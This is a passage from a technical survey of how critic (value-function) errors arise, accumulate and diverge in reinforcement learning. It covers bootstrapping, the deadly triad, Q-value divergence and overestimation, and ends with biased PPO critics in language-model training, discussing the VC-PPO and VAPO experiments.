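| Residual minimisation | Most added noise | 0.07 | 63% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | No added noise | 45.58 | 2% |
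| Fitted Q-evaluation | Most added noise | 483.69 | 10% |

The worst critic in this table has the lowest Bellman error. Residual minimisation can lower its loss by moving the next prediction to match the current one, even when no data support the change. Fitted Q-evaluation cannot do this, but it depends on reasonably accurate network estimates for missing actions during training.

On data from the policy itself, Bellman error correlated strongly with value error among critics trained by the same method. A falling Bellman error can therefore be a sign of progress within one method, but Bellman error is not a safe way to compare different methods.

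### How errors add up over a long task

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) examines whether bootstrapping becomes less accurate as tasks get longer. The experiments use Q-learning, which estimates a separate value Q(s, a) for each action and builds its target from the next action with the highest estimated value. The main test is a "combination lock" with H states in a row and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal.

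One experiment compared one-step targets with 64-step targets on task horizons H between 256 and 4,096, with γ = 1. The data covered all states and actions evenly, and the correct values were the same for both methods. The two critics had similar TD errors, but the one-step critic's value errors were much larger, and its performance fell faster as H grew. Its value errors also increased with distance from the goal within an episode. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target-network updates helped little or not at all.

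Park and colleagues then tested four standard methods on four difficult simulated robotics tasks, with datasets of up to a billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual size. No method solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on a task with eight cubes. A network with 591 million parameters did not solve that task either. Switching one method from one-step to n-step targets, with the same network, improved final performance on many tasks.

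The critic caused only part of this difficulty. A long task can also be hard for the policy, even when the values are accurate. On some tasks, including the one with eight cubes, the only methods that had any success split the policy into a part that chose subgoals and a part that pursued them. None of the methods mastered all four tasks.

In November 2026, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, gave a formula for the accumulation. They considered an undiscounted chain in which each step leads to one next state and the final value is known. The residual at a step is the estimate minus its one-step target. As in the Bellman error formula with γ = 1, each residual equals the error at that step minus the error at the next. Adding the residuals from any step to the end cancels everything in between:

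value error at step t = sum of the residuals from step t to the end

This holds for any critic at any moment in training. How fast the sum grows depends on the signs of the residuals. Xu and colleagues assumed that, across training runs, the residuals average zero, have equal variance and are only weakly correlated. Under these assumptions, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of steps left. With residuals of about 0.001 over 1,000 steps, the error at the start is about 0.03. If all the residuals have the same sign, the error is about 1, the largest possible in a task with rewards between 0 and 1.

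The paper describes cases in which the error grows faster or slower than the square root of the task length. If the true values are all negative and the critic shrinks its estimates towards zero, every residual is positive and the error grows in proportion to the length. If the residuals are negatively correlated, they partly cancel, and the error can grow more slowly than the square root. In a value table that has converged exactly, all residuals are zero, so no error accumulates. Networks with limited capacity, unfinished training and delayed target networks all leave nonzero residuals.

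Discounting limits how much error accumulates because it gives distant residuals less weight. If the residuals are uncorrelated, the squared error at the start is at most 1/(1 − γ²) times the squared residual. At γ = 0.995, this factor is about 100, however long the task.

In their experiment, error grew with task length, as the formula predicts, but much faster. On a combination lock with error-free data, the one-step critic's error grew by three orders of magnitude between H = 512 and H = 4,096. The square-root rule predicts growth by a factor of only 2.8 if the residuals stay the same size. Most of the increase must therefore have come from something the rule holds fixed. The residuals may have been larger in the longer task, for instance because a million updates were not enough to train the critic fully.

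The same sum can be worked out for λ-returns when the policy generates its own data. This is again an illustration and not a published result. Let the residual now mean the estimate minus its average λ-return target. The same random walk then gives

error at the start = residual at the start + (1 − λ) × sum of all later residuals

For 1,000 steps and residuals of about 0.001, the error at the start is:

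| λ | Unrelated residuals | Residuals with the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The table assumes that residuals are the same size at every λ, but the noisier targets at higher λ can leave larger residuals when data are limited.

### What longer backups cost

An n-step target reduces the number of times a prediction feeds into another prediction from H to about H/n. With data from a different policy, however, it brings in a new bias. The target follows the actions in the dataset for n steps, and some of those may be worse than what the policy under evaluation would do. Xu and colleagues combined both effects in one approximate formula:

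(typical error at the start)² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × Ā²

L is the mean squared n-step TD error, and Ā is the average advantage of the recorded actions that the targets pass through. The first term shrinks as n grows, while the second grows with the square of n because bad actions all push the targets in the same direction.

With H = 1,000 and, for simplicity, L = 1 at every n, one-step targets give a typical error of about 32. Ten-step targets reduce this to about 13 if the recorded actions have an average advantage of −0.01, but increase it to about 46 if the average is −0.05. When the recorded actions come from the policy being evaluated, their average advantage is zero and the second term disappears, so the trade-off applies mainly to data from earlier versions of the policy or from other policies.

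Xu and colleagues tested the second term by inserting wrong actions into the combination-lock data. The 64-step critic, which had not accumulated errors on clean data, became far less accurate. The wrong actions did not affect one-step learning, but it still had large errors in long tasks.

At each recorded action, one method extends the target only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of a few alternatives sampled from a model of the data. Otherwise, it uses a prediction at that point. On six groups of simulated robotics tasks, the method reached an average success rate of 74%, compared with 49% for eight-step targets, the best of the simpler TD methods. Extending every target as far as the 16-step window allowed gave the worst average result.

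About 77% of the successful targets covered one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six. Much of the gain therefore came from choosing which targets to extend, not from carrying rewards back over many steps. That choice depends on the critic's ratings, so a critic that ranks actions wrongly can extend the wrong targets.

Action chunking also avoids the bias from recorded actions, but it does so by having the critic score a block of h actions as one decision. Those actions are then part of what the critic evaluates, and the next prediction comes only after the block ends. However, the agent cannot react to what happens during a block, so the best policy of this kind can be worse than the best policy that chooses one action at a time.

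Song, Park and Lee (2026), in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, analysed this exchange in March 2026. They modelled each round of one-step learning as an exact update plus random noise with a mean of zero and an expected squared size of at most σ². If the exact update is linear and shrinks distances by a factor of γ, the expected squared error eventually satisfies

expected squared error ≤ σ² / (1 − γ²)

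At γ = 0.99, the typical error can reach about 7.1 times the noise in a single round. The tighter bound for the TD solution has the same factor, but here it comes from fresh noise in every round instead of a fixed limit on what the critic can represent. Using blocks of h actions changes the accumulation factor from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ). At γ = 0.99, five-action blocks reduce it from 100 to about 20.

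Their method trains both kinds of critic and pulls the one-step critic towards the chunked one with strength β. Let d be the distance between the chunked critic and the correct values. When the exact update is linear, as it is for a fixed policy, the bound becomes

σ² / [(1 + β)² − γ²] + β²d² / (1 + β − γ)²

The first term is accumulated noise, which falls as β grows. The second is the error that the chunked critic passes on. For example, when γ = 0.99, σ² = 1 and d² = 50, one-step learning alone has a bound of about 50, and the chunked critic has a squared error of 50. With β = 0.01, the two terms are 25 and 12.5, so the combined bound is 37.5.

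Q-learning always picks the highest-rated next action, which makes its update nonlinear and adds a third term to the bound. Song and colleagues proved that some β still gives a lower bound than the chunked critic's error. They guarantee that it also beats the one-step bound only if d times a measure of the update's curvature is less than 2(1 − γ)/(1 + γ). This limit is only about 0.01 at γ = 0.99, and it shrinks further as γ approaches 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can still help when the condition isn't met. In a small grid world with artificial noise in the targets, the combined critic was more accurate than the one-step or chunked critic. The one-step critic had large errors far from the goal, while the chunked critic had persistent errors at intermediate states.

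## When an error feeds its own growth

The errors described so far either faded or settled at a fixed size, as with the stable but biased solutions of the last section. An error can also grow without limit when raising an estimate raises its own target by a larger amount, so that training widens the gap it is supposed to close.

### Two states and one parameter

In a standard example, state X leads to state Y, the episode then ends, and there are no rewards. The critic has a single parameter w and estimates the value of X as w and the value of Y as 2w. Both true values are zero, so w = 0 is exactly right. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1.

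Suppose that w starts at 10 and training updates only X. The target for X is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the TD error is 8 and w rises by 0.8 to 10.8. But the estimate for Y has now risen to 21.6, which puts the new target for X at 19.44. The estimate rose by 0.8 and its target by 1.44, so the TD error is now 8.64. Every further update does the same:

w ← w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w

After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its initial size. A smaller step size slows the growth but does not stop it.

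An update at Y pulls the other way. The episode ends after Y, so the target there is zero and the TD error is −2w. The estimate for Y changes by 2 for each unit of w, which makes the update 0.1 × (−2w) × 2 = −0.4w. If training makes one update at each state from the same w, the result is

w ← w + 0.08w − 0.4w = 0.68w

and the error soon disappears. One update at Y cancels five at X, so w grows only if X gets more than five times as many updates as Y.

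This cannot happen when the evaluated policy generates the data, because every visit to X leads to a visit to Y. It can happen with off-policy data. If the policy that collected the data usually takes actions at Y that the evaluated policy never would, the learner has to leave out those transitions because they contain no information about the evaluated policy. It can also happen when a learner replays some stored transitions more often than others.

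van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, credit the example to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy and discuss a version in which equal numbers of updates at X and Y are not enough. If Y leads back to itself and never ends the episode, each update at Y corrects w only slightly. At γ = 0.99, it takes about 25 updates at Y to cancel one at X. The policy itself would supply them, since it stays at Y for a long time, but a dataset that contains X and Y equally often does not. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* uses the same loop to show that the correct solution can repel the learner: w = 0 is a point of rest, but any small deviation from it grows.

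A target network only slows the growth, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out. With updates at X alone and a target copy that refreshes every 50 updates, w grows to almost 1.8 times its old value between refreshes. Without the copy, the same 50 updates would multiply w by 47.

### The deadly triad

The example needs three ingredients: bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data. Sutton and Barto named this combination the "deadly triad", and removing any one of the three stops the growth here:

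- With Monte Carlo targets, the target for X is the observed return of zero, and each update at X shrinks w by 10%.
- With a table, an update at X leaves Y alone. If Y never gets an update, X ends up at 0.9 times Y's wrong value and stays there.
- With data from the evaluated policy, the updates at Y outweigh those at X.

Murphy traces the instability to the semi-gradient update, which does not minimise any fixed objective.

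The triad makes divergence possible but not certain. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the stability of a critic built on a weighted sum of features depends on a matrix that combines the features, the policy's transitions and the frequency of each state in the data. The critic is always stable on data from the policy itself, but it may not be when the data distribution is very different. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves that off-policy learning converges without any change to the algorithm when the policy makes each transition as often as its reverse. That result does not cover the example, because the step from X to Y has no reverse.

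DQN, the Atari system with the target network, combines all three ingredients, yet it learned to play many games. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of it on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. They limited each reward to between −1 and 1 and set γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate went beyond that limit.

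Soft divergence was common. Estimates often grew past a million, but they never grew without bound and usually fell back below 100. The researchers reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by adding a second learnable parameter u, which made the estimates w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The values rose sharply, then converged to zero. With extra parameters, training can separate X from Y, which is impossible with a single shared parameter.

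Each ingredient of the triad had a measurable effect. In ordinary Q-learning without a target network, soft divergence occurred in 94% of runs with one-step targets but only 21% with ten-step targets. Replaying transitions with large TD errors more often, which moves the data further from what the policy would produce, raised the soft divergence rate from 52% to 77%. The researchers expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less, but the rate was 53% for small networks and 67% for larger ones.

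Agents with unrealistic value estimates usually played poorly. In some runs, the agent played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, presumably because the ranking of the actions was still roughly right.

### Predicting divergence in a neural network

In the two-state example, growth depends on how far an update at X moves the estimate for Y. Yue, Lu and colleagues measured the same quantity in a neural network for Q-learning from a fixed dataset, and called the growth "self-excitation" (*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, 2023).

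Their main tool is the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and y, the kernel K(x, y) measures how much a small training step that raises the prediction at x also raises the prediction at y. It is the inner product of the gradients of the two predictions. Bengio and colleagues measured this quantity in Atari games and called it function interference. In the example, K(X, X) = 1 and K(X, Y) = 2.

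Let u be the list of TD errors on all transitions in the dataset, here as estimate minus target. Yue and colleagues prove that if the learning rate η is very small and the highest-rated next actions do not change, one training step turns u into

(I + ηA)u, where A = γK(next, current) − K(current, current)

The matrix I leaves u unchanged, and A adds the effect of training. The first term of A is the movement of the targets, and the second is the usual correction, which moves each estimate towards its target. For updates at X alone, A is the number 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and with η = 0.1 the error grows by the factor 1.08 found earlier.

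With many transitions, the eigenvalues of A take the place of this number. Each eigenvalue corresponds to a pattern of TD errors that a training step rescales without changing its shape. If an eigenvalue has a positive real part, its pattern grows at every step and eventually dominates the others. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, every pattern fades. In the two-state example with updates at both states, the TD errors follow a pattern with eigenvalue −3.2, so each step multiplies them by 1 − 0.32 = 0.68.

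In a real network, the kernel changes as the weights change, but Yue and colleagues observed that after some point in training both the kernel's direction and the highest-rated actions became nearly constant. Their prediction of divergence assumes this, though they do not know why it happens. They tested the prediction on datasets of simulated robot control with different values of the discount factor γ. The runs in which the largest eigenvalue became positive were the ones whose estimates later passed a million. A higher γ, which gives the moving targets more weight, made divergence more likely.

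The theory also predicts how fast the estimates grow. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, the growth is faster than exponential, and the inverse of the error's size falls in a straight line. A line that reaches zero means an infinite error at a definite step. Yue and colleagues fitted the line to steps 450 to 500 of one run:

1/(size of error) ≈ 0.87 − 0.00144 × step

The fit predicted a crash at step 605, and when training continued, the network's predictions and parameters stopped being valid numbers at that step. On the fitted line, the error is still only about 7 at step 500 and about 50 at step 590, so a developer who watched only its size would have had little warning. Growth is slower with Adam, the optimiser most developers use. The theory predicts that a three-layer network's estimates will then grow with the cube of the number of steps, and the experiments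 matched this.

Analysis of the kernel also suggested a remedy, layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard mean and spread. In a plain two-layer network, a training step at the point (0.1, 0.2) moved the prediction at the distant point (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as the prediction at the trained point. With layer normalization, the influence was greatest at the trained point and faded with distance, as one would expect. In robot-control tests, layer normalization kept the largest eigenvalue low and the estimates stable. Weight decay and dropout, two other common ways of restraining a network, did not prevent divergence.

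Layer normalization helped most when data were scarce. When the researchers kept only 1% of the transitions in nine datasets, it raised the total score of one established method from 50 to 300 and of another from 70 to 228. With the full datasets it made little difference. In two tasks where the agent collected its own data, layer normalization also let a standard method work as well without a target network as with one. The eigenvalue analysis does not cover that setting, because new transitions keep changing the kernel.

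### Picking the highest estimate

Q-learning also introduces error because its target uses the highest estimate among the next actions, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose ten actions are equally good and their estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest is about 0.15 too high on average. If this happens at every state in every round, bootstrapping accumulates the excesses. At γ = 0.99, the overestimate settles at about 15, a hundred times the error from a single choice.

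Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this systematic overestimation as a prime source of failures when researchers combined Q-learning with neural networks and similar methods. Overestimation differs from self-excitation because each round in the calculation above adds the same amount and the discount limits the total, whereas each update in the two-state example is larger than the one before. The two can occur together, because taking a maximum keeps adding positive errors that a badly coupled network can then amplify.

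Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one set of estimates to pick the action and another to supply its value. If their errors are independent, the errors in the target average to zero, because the estimate that made an action look best does not enter the target. In practice, many systems use the current network to pick and the target network to evaluate, which combines this benefit with that of a delayed copy.

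Van Hasselt and colleagues separated the two benefits by reversing the roles. The target network picked the action and the current network evaluated it, so this version can reduce overestimation but has no delayed value in its targets. Across all settings, soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning, 33% with the reversed version and about 10% with the usual double version. Both changes helped, but neither removed the problem. Heavy prioritisation of large TD errors raised the rate for the usual double version from 2% to 23%.

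Overestimation can arise without an explicit maximum. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, studied robot-control methods in which the policy changes its actions to raise the critic's estimate. This moves the policy toward actions the critic overrates, much as a maximum does. They proved that this leads to overestimates under basic assumptions. They also found clear overestimates in two tasks when they compared the critic's average estimate with the returns of 1,000 episodes in each. They described a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action, the policy takes it more often, and the critic's next targets include its inflated value.

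Using the target network for the second set of estimates helped little here, because the policy changed so slowly that the current and target networks were nearly the same. The TD3 algorithm instead trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. This can make the estimates too low, but underestimates tend not to enter later targets, because the policy favors overrated actions and avoids underrated ones.

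### Errors that new data do not correct

If an agent overrates an action and then tries it, the disappointing result should lower the estimate. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset never gets that result. Its targets may contain values for actions that the dataset does not include at the state being evaluated, and nothing in the data corrects those values. Researchers call the resulting mistakes extrapolation errors. Taking a maximum over actions makes them worse because it tends to select the untried action that the network overrates most.

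Yue and colleagues observed an extreme form of this. As the estimates diverged, the highest-rated actions moved to the edge of the allowed range, where a network without normalization tends to give large values. The estimates for recorded actions then followed the estimates for these extreme actions upward.

The usual remedies lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions or keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Yue and colleagues showed a drawback of the second approach in a simulated maze. With a weak constraint, the agent did fairly well at first, but then its value estimates diverged and its score fell to zero. A constraint twenty times as strong tied the policy so closely to the poor recorded behaviour that the agent never got out of the maze. Combining the weak constraint with layer normalization gave stable values and good results.

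Collecting new data does not always correct these errors. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, compared Q-learning on bootstrapped targets with learning in a task where each decision ends the episode, so the target is the real reward. In the one-step task, the agent tried the actions it overrated and the errors shrank, which they called "corrective feedback". With bootstrapped targets, the error often rose in the states the agent visited most. If the next state's estimate is wrong, training on more visits only fits the current estimate more closely to a wrong target.

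Their example is a tree with seven states: a root, two branches and four leaves. Only the leaves give rewards, but they get the least training. Every episode passes through the root and reaches only one leaf, so the average leaf gets a quarter as many updates as the root. The critic also shares parameters between states at different levels, so an update towards a wrong target near the root can spoil a correct leaf estimate.

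Kumar and colleagues proved that this can make learning extremely slow. They constructed tasks with 2ᴴ states in which the critic's features can represent the correct values almost perfectly. Even so, Q-learning on data from its latest policy needs a number of exact updates at least proportional to γ⁻ᴴ to converge, if it converges at all. At γ = 0.9, this minimum rises tenfold each time H increases by 22. The bound also holds when the learner mixes in data from all its earlier policies.

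Their experiments gave the learner every possible transition and varied only the weight of each, which ruled out a lack of exploration as the cause. Training on data weighted by the latest policy's visits sometimes settled far from the correct values, even though the network could represent them. Mixing in data from earlier policies made this less common, but errors still rose sharply at times, even after the policy had become almost optimal. Sparse or noisy rewards made learning worse.

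Their method, DisCor, gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong:

weight ∝ exp(−γ × estimated error at the next step / τ)

where τ sets how sharply the weights differ. States near real rewards therefore count for more at first, and earlier states gain weight as the estimates they depend on improve. To estimate the error at a step, DisCor adds the size of the current TD error to the discounted error estimate for the next step. This resembles the sum of residuals in the previous section, except that errors of opposite sign cannot cancel. The error estimate is itself bootstrapped, so it can also be wrong. A version that used the true errors did somewhat better in small tasks where the researchers could calculate them.

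When one agent had to learn ten robot tasks together, DisCor's success rate was 50% higher than that of the same algorithm without the weights. The benefit was small on easier standard tasks. Replaying transitions with large TD errors more often did poorly in the robot experiments. A large TD error can mean that the target is wrong, in which case extra training on it does harm.

### A reward that raises its own target

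*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a loop that combines selection with shared parameters. Many Atari agents use one network to process the screen and a separate output for each action. Successive screens look alike, so an update that raises an action's value on one screen also raises it on the next.

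Suppose an agent fires and immediately gets a reward. Training raises the estimate for firing on that screen and, through the shared network, on the next one. Firing may then have the highest estimate on the next screen, in which case the target uses that estimate. The higher target again raises the estimate for firing. Chen and colleagues call this a "self-reinforcing trap".

As evidence, they trained an agent on the game *Alien*, which has 18 actions, and counted how often the action in the target matched the action just taken. A random choice would match about twice in a batch of 32 transitions, but the count stayed well above that throughout training. The two actions are therefore linked, though the loop may not be the only reason, since repeating an action is often the right choice in a game.

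The loop has a limit in an idealised case where training replays one rewarded transition again and again and the next estimate always equals the current one. The estimate Q then moves towards r + γQ, where r is the reward, and settles at

Q = r / (1 − γ)

If the reward is 1 and nothing follows it, the correct value is 1, but at γ = 0.99 the estimate rises to 100.

This limit and the runaway growth in the two-state example are cases of one calculation. Suppose that the next estimate is always c times the current one. The estimate then settles at r/(1 − γc) if γc is below 1, and grows without limit if γc is above 1. For a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99:

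| Next estimate as a multiple of the current one (c) | Where the estimate settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 1.02 | grows without limit |

In the table, the trap corresponds to c = 1 and the two-state example to c = 2. Rewards in the earlier Atari experiment were at most 1, so the idealised trap could not have pushed an estimate beyond 100, the threshold for soft divergence. Van Hasselt and colleagues saw estimates above a million, which must have had an additional cause, such as c above 1 for some transitions.

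To break the loop, Chen and colleagues did not allow the target of a rewarded transition to use the same action again. Of the four games they compared, this clearly improved the score only on *Alien*, while the unrestricted version did about as well or slightly better on the other three. They suggest that the loop does more harm on *Alien* because its rewards are frequent, and that a little self-reinforcement may help when rewards are rare. The restriction also excludes the best action from the target in any state where repeating the previous action is best.

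### Which conditions hold for a PPO critic

A critic that PPO trains on text from a recent version of the policy uses function approximation. Two prefixes that differ by one token share almost all their text, so an update to the value of one will usually move the value of the other by a similar amount. The critic also bootstraps unless its lambda is 1, and without bootstrapping the loop cannot start.

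The other conditions are weaker or absent. The critic estimates the average result of the policy's own tokens, so its target contains no maximum and no value for an untried token. Training data come from the current policy or one a few updates older. The critic normally trains on every token of a response, including the last, where the target is the actual score. In the two-state example, this means an update at X always comes with one at Y.

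For a critic built on a weighted sum of features, a short calculation shows how much this matters. It is an illustration, not a published result, and uses one-step targets, the case with the most bootstrapping. As in the two-state example, the critic has one parameter w and there is no reward, since rewards affect where w settles but not whether it does. Let the estimate at token t be φₜw, let γ = 1, and let the critic make one update at each of the T tokens from the same w. The total change in w is the step size times w times

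½[φₑₙ𝒹² − φ₁² − sum of (φₜ₊₁ − φₜ)² over all T steps]

where φₑₙ𝒹, which also serves as φₜ₊₁ in the last step, belongs to the prediction after the last token. If the response really ends there, φₑₙ𝒹 is zero. The bracket then cannot be positive, so w shrinks or stays the same, however strongly the tokens share parameters. The same argument works for any number of parameters. The correction can be slow, though. If φ is 1 at every token of a 2,000-token response, the first 1,999 updates have no effect and the last one does all the work.

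Cutting responses short can reverse the result. Suppose φ rises evenly from 1 to 2 over 1,000 tokens. A complete response contributes about −2.5. If training cuts the response off at that point and uses the critic's prediction in place of the missing text, the contribution is about +1.5. The error would then grow if more than five in eight responses were cut. The data are off-policy in the relevant sense, because the policy would have continued past the cut but the critic never trains on those later states. Leaving some tokens out of the critic's training, or reusing old responses for too long, could cause a similar imbalance.

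The theory gives less assurance for real critics, which are neural networks. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that training can diverge even on data from the current policy. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that TD learning on such data converges for one class of very wide networks, but *Sampling Complexity of TD and PPO in RKHS* (2025) describes TD with nonlinear critics in general as less well understood. Language models normalise the signals in their layers, which may limit the long-range coupling that Yue and colleagues found, but that study used small networks for robot control.

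The policy can still create a weaker loop. When the policy lambda is below 1, training can make the policy more likely to generate a prefix whose value the critic overestimates. The next batch then contains more responses that start with that prefix, along with their actual scores. With a low critic lambda, it can take many rounds for those scores to correct the estimate, and the policy may keep favouring the prefix until then.

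The conditions therefore imply that a PPO critic's errors will usually fade slowly or settle into a lasting bias, and that runaway growth will be rare. The two failures should also look different during training. A critic whose errors feed their own growth will eventually predict values outside the range of possible scores, such as 3 when the highest score is 1, while a biased critic can stay within that range throughout.

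## Critics that start out biased in language-model training

A PPO critic's errors usually fade, but the policy trains on them in the meantime. A systematic error at the start can therefore damage the policy within the first few rounds, even if the critic's targets are correct. Initializing the critic as a copy of the reward model, which is common, introduces such an error.

### Starting from the reward model

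Copying the reward model to initialise the critic seems a sensible shortcut, because the reward model can already distinguish good responses from bad ones. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, did this when they reproduced an early OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts. They cited earlier evidence that it improves the policy's first updates and limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model.

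A reward model learns only from complete responses. Its loss applies to the score at the end token, which closes the response, so training does not determine the scores at earlier tokens. In the models that Huang and colleagues trained, those earlier scores were almost always negative. In one summary, the first six tokens scored between −4.5 and −7.0, and the last four scored −3.9, −1.8, 0.2 and 0.65.

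The critic has to predict the finished response's score. If the policy usually scores about 0.65 on this post, the correct value is about 0.65 from the first token onward. The copied critic would start five to eight points too low.

### How the error shortens responses

GAE adds up TD errors, and each of them contains the difference between two neighbouring predictions. Let eₜ be the critic's error at token t, with γ = 1. On average, the errors add this amount to the advantage:

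(eₜ₊₁ − eₜ) + λ(eₜ₊₂ − eₜ₊₁) + λ²(eₜ₊₃ − eₜ₊₂) + …

The sum runs to the end of the response, where the error is zero. If the error is the same number b at every token before that, every difference is zero except the last, and the sum is −bλᴰ⁻¹, where D is the number of tokens still to write. If the error rises by m per token, each difference is m, and far from the end the sum approaches m/(1 − λ), which is 20m at λ = 0.95.

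For a response of 1,000 tokens and λ = 0.95, a critic that is too low adds the following to the advantage:

| Tokens still to write | Error of −1 at every token | Error rising evenly from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.377 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

A constant error affects the advantages of only the last few dozen tokens, while a slope in the error raises the advantages of nearly all the earlier tokens. Even a bonus of 0.02 can matter for early tokens, because at this λ the final score has almost no effect on their advantages. Many PPO implementations also rescale each batch of advantages to unit variance, which can enlarge small errors.

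Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, observed the sloping pattern in a critic copied from a reward model and used for long mathematical reasoning. Its predictions rose with position, and the upward error in the advantages was larger for earlier tokens. The policy's responses then became much shorter, which they attributed to this preference for early tokens. The summary from Huang and colleagues differs, with a long low stretch and a jump near the end, so the shape of the error probably varies between reward models.

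The explanation leaves out a step. A bonus that is the same for every possible next token acts as a baseline, so it does not change the average direction of the policy's updates. The error can shorten responses only if it favours ending over continuing. The following illustration, which is not a published result, shows how this can happen.

Suppose the policy can either finish now or write D more tokens, and the critic is too low by c at every unfinished state ahead. The advantage of finishing contains the real score. The advantage of continuing contains mostly predictions, which are too low. Finishing therefore looks better than it is by

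c(1 − λᴰ⁻¹)

At λ = 0.95 and D = 100, this is 99% of c. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, and 100 more tokens of reasoning would raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 70%. The average score would rise by 0.4. But if the critic's estimates are 0.5 too low, finishing still looks better by about 0.1, and the policy learns to stop early. At λ = 1, the bias disappears because both advantages use real scores.

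Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, gave another explanation for response length, one that does not require a biased critic. With a policy λ below 1, the final reward has noticeable weight only in about the last 1/(1 − λ) tokens. Averaged over a response of T tokens, its contribution is about R/(T(1 − λ)), where R is the final reward minus the last prediction. Longer responses reduce the average effect of both reward and punishment, so they concluded that PPO favours short responses when rewards are positive and long ones when rewards are negative. In their experiment, they trained a small model on four problems that it never solved, and its loss fell as its responses grew longer.

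This account does not fit the collapse well. The checker in Yuan and colleagues' experiments gave −1 for a wrong answer, and the collapsed model got nearly all its test problems wrong. If it also got nearly all its training problems wrong, its responses should have grown longer again. The account also depends on inferring the policy's preference from the size of the loss, but the gradient is what changes the policy.

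### The VC-PPO experiments

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance trained the open model Qwen2.5 32B, first fine-tuning it on a few dozen examples of the required format. The training problems came from past rounds of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), along with some difficult artificial problems. The reward depended only on the answer, and there was no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so nothing in the reward favoured short reasoning. With λ = 0.95 for both policy and critic, accuracy and response length nevertheless fell as soon as training began.

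Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) makes two changes to PPO. The first is value pretraining, which keeps the policy fixed and trains the critic on the actual scores of the policy's responses, which are Monte Carlo targets. Policy training then starts with this critic. The second change is to use separate lambdas, 1 for the critic and a value below 1 for the policy.

During pretraining, the critic's loss fell quickly and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpreted the fast phase as learning the range of the scores and the slow phase as learning which tokens help. After 100 steps of policy training, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with 100 steps and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspected that 150 steps had overfitted the critic. With a pretrained critic, the collapse in length no longer occurred.

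With responses of up to 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. The team tested the parts of the method with a limit of 8,000 tokens:

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO without separate lambdas | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

The row without separate lambdas seems to show what happens when a pretrained critic learns from its own predictions. A further experiment in the paper suggests otherwise. It kept the critic lambda at 1 and varied only the policy lambda:

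| Policy lambda | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

The 29.4% appears in both tables. The two entries also have the same scores on AIME over 32 attempts (66.7%) and on a set of science questions (46.9%), and differ only in their programming scores (9.9 and 8.4). Most likely, the version "without separate lambdas" used λ = 1 for both policy and critic. In that case, neither version had a bootstrapped critic target, so the gap between 29.4% and 41.9% measures the benefit of lowering the policy lambda from 1 to 0.99, not any harm from bootstrapping the critic's target.

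The gain from 5.6% to 29.4% is also hard to attribute to one change, because the comparison adds value pretraining and also raises both lambdas from 0.95 to 1. The paper reports no results for a pretrained critic with λ = 0.95 or for separate lambdas without pretraining, although it discusses removing either part.

*VAPO* (2025), a follow-up from the same company, supplies one of the missing comparisons. It adds five further changes to VC-PPO and then removes each part in turn. These are its scores on AIME 2024:

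| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5% |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11% |
| VAPO without separate lambdas | 33% |
| VAPO | 60% |

The version without value pretraining still used a critic lambda of 1, so its critic trained on actual scores, but it collapsed just as plain PPO did. An initial error in the critic can therefore ruin the policy even when the critic's target uses no bootstrapping.

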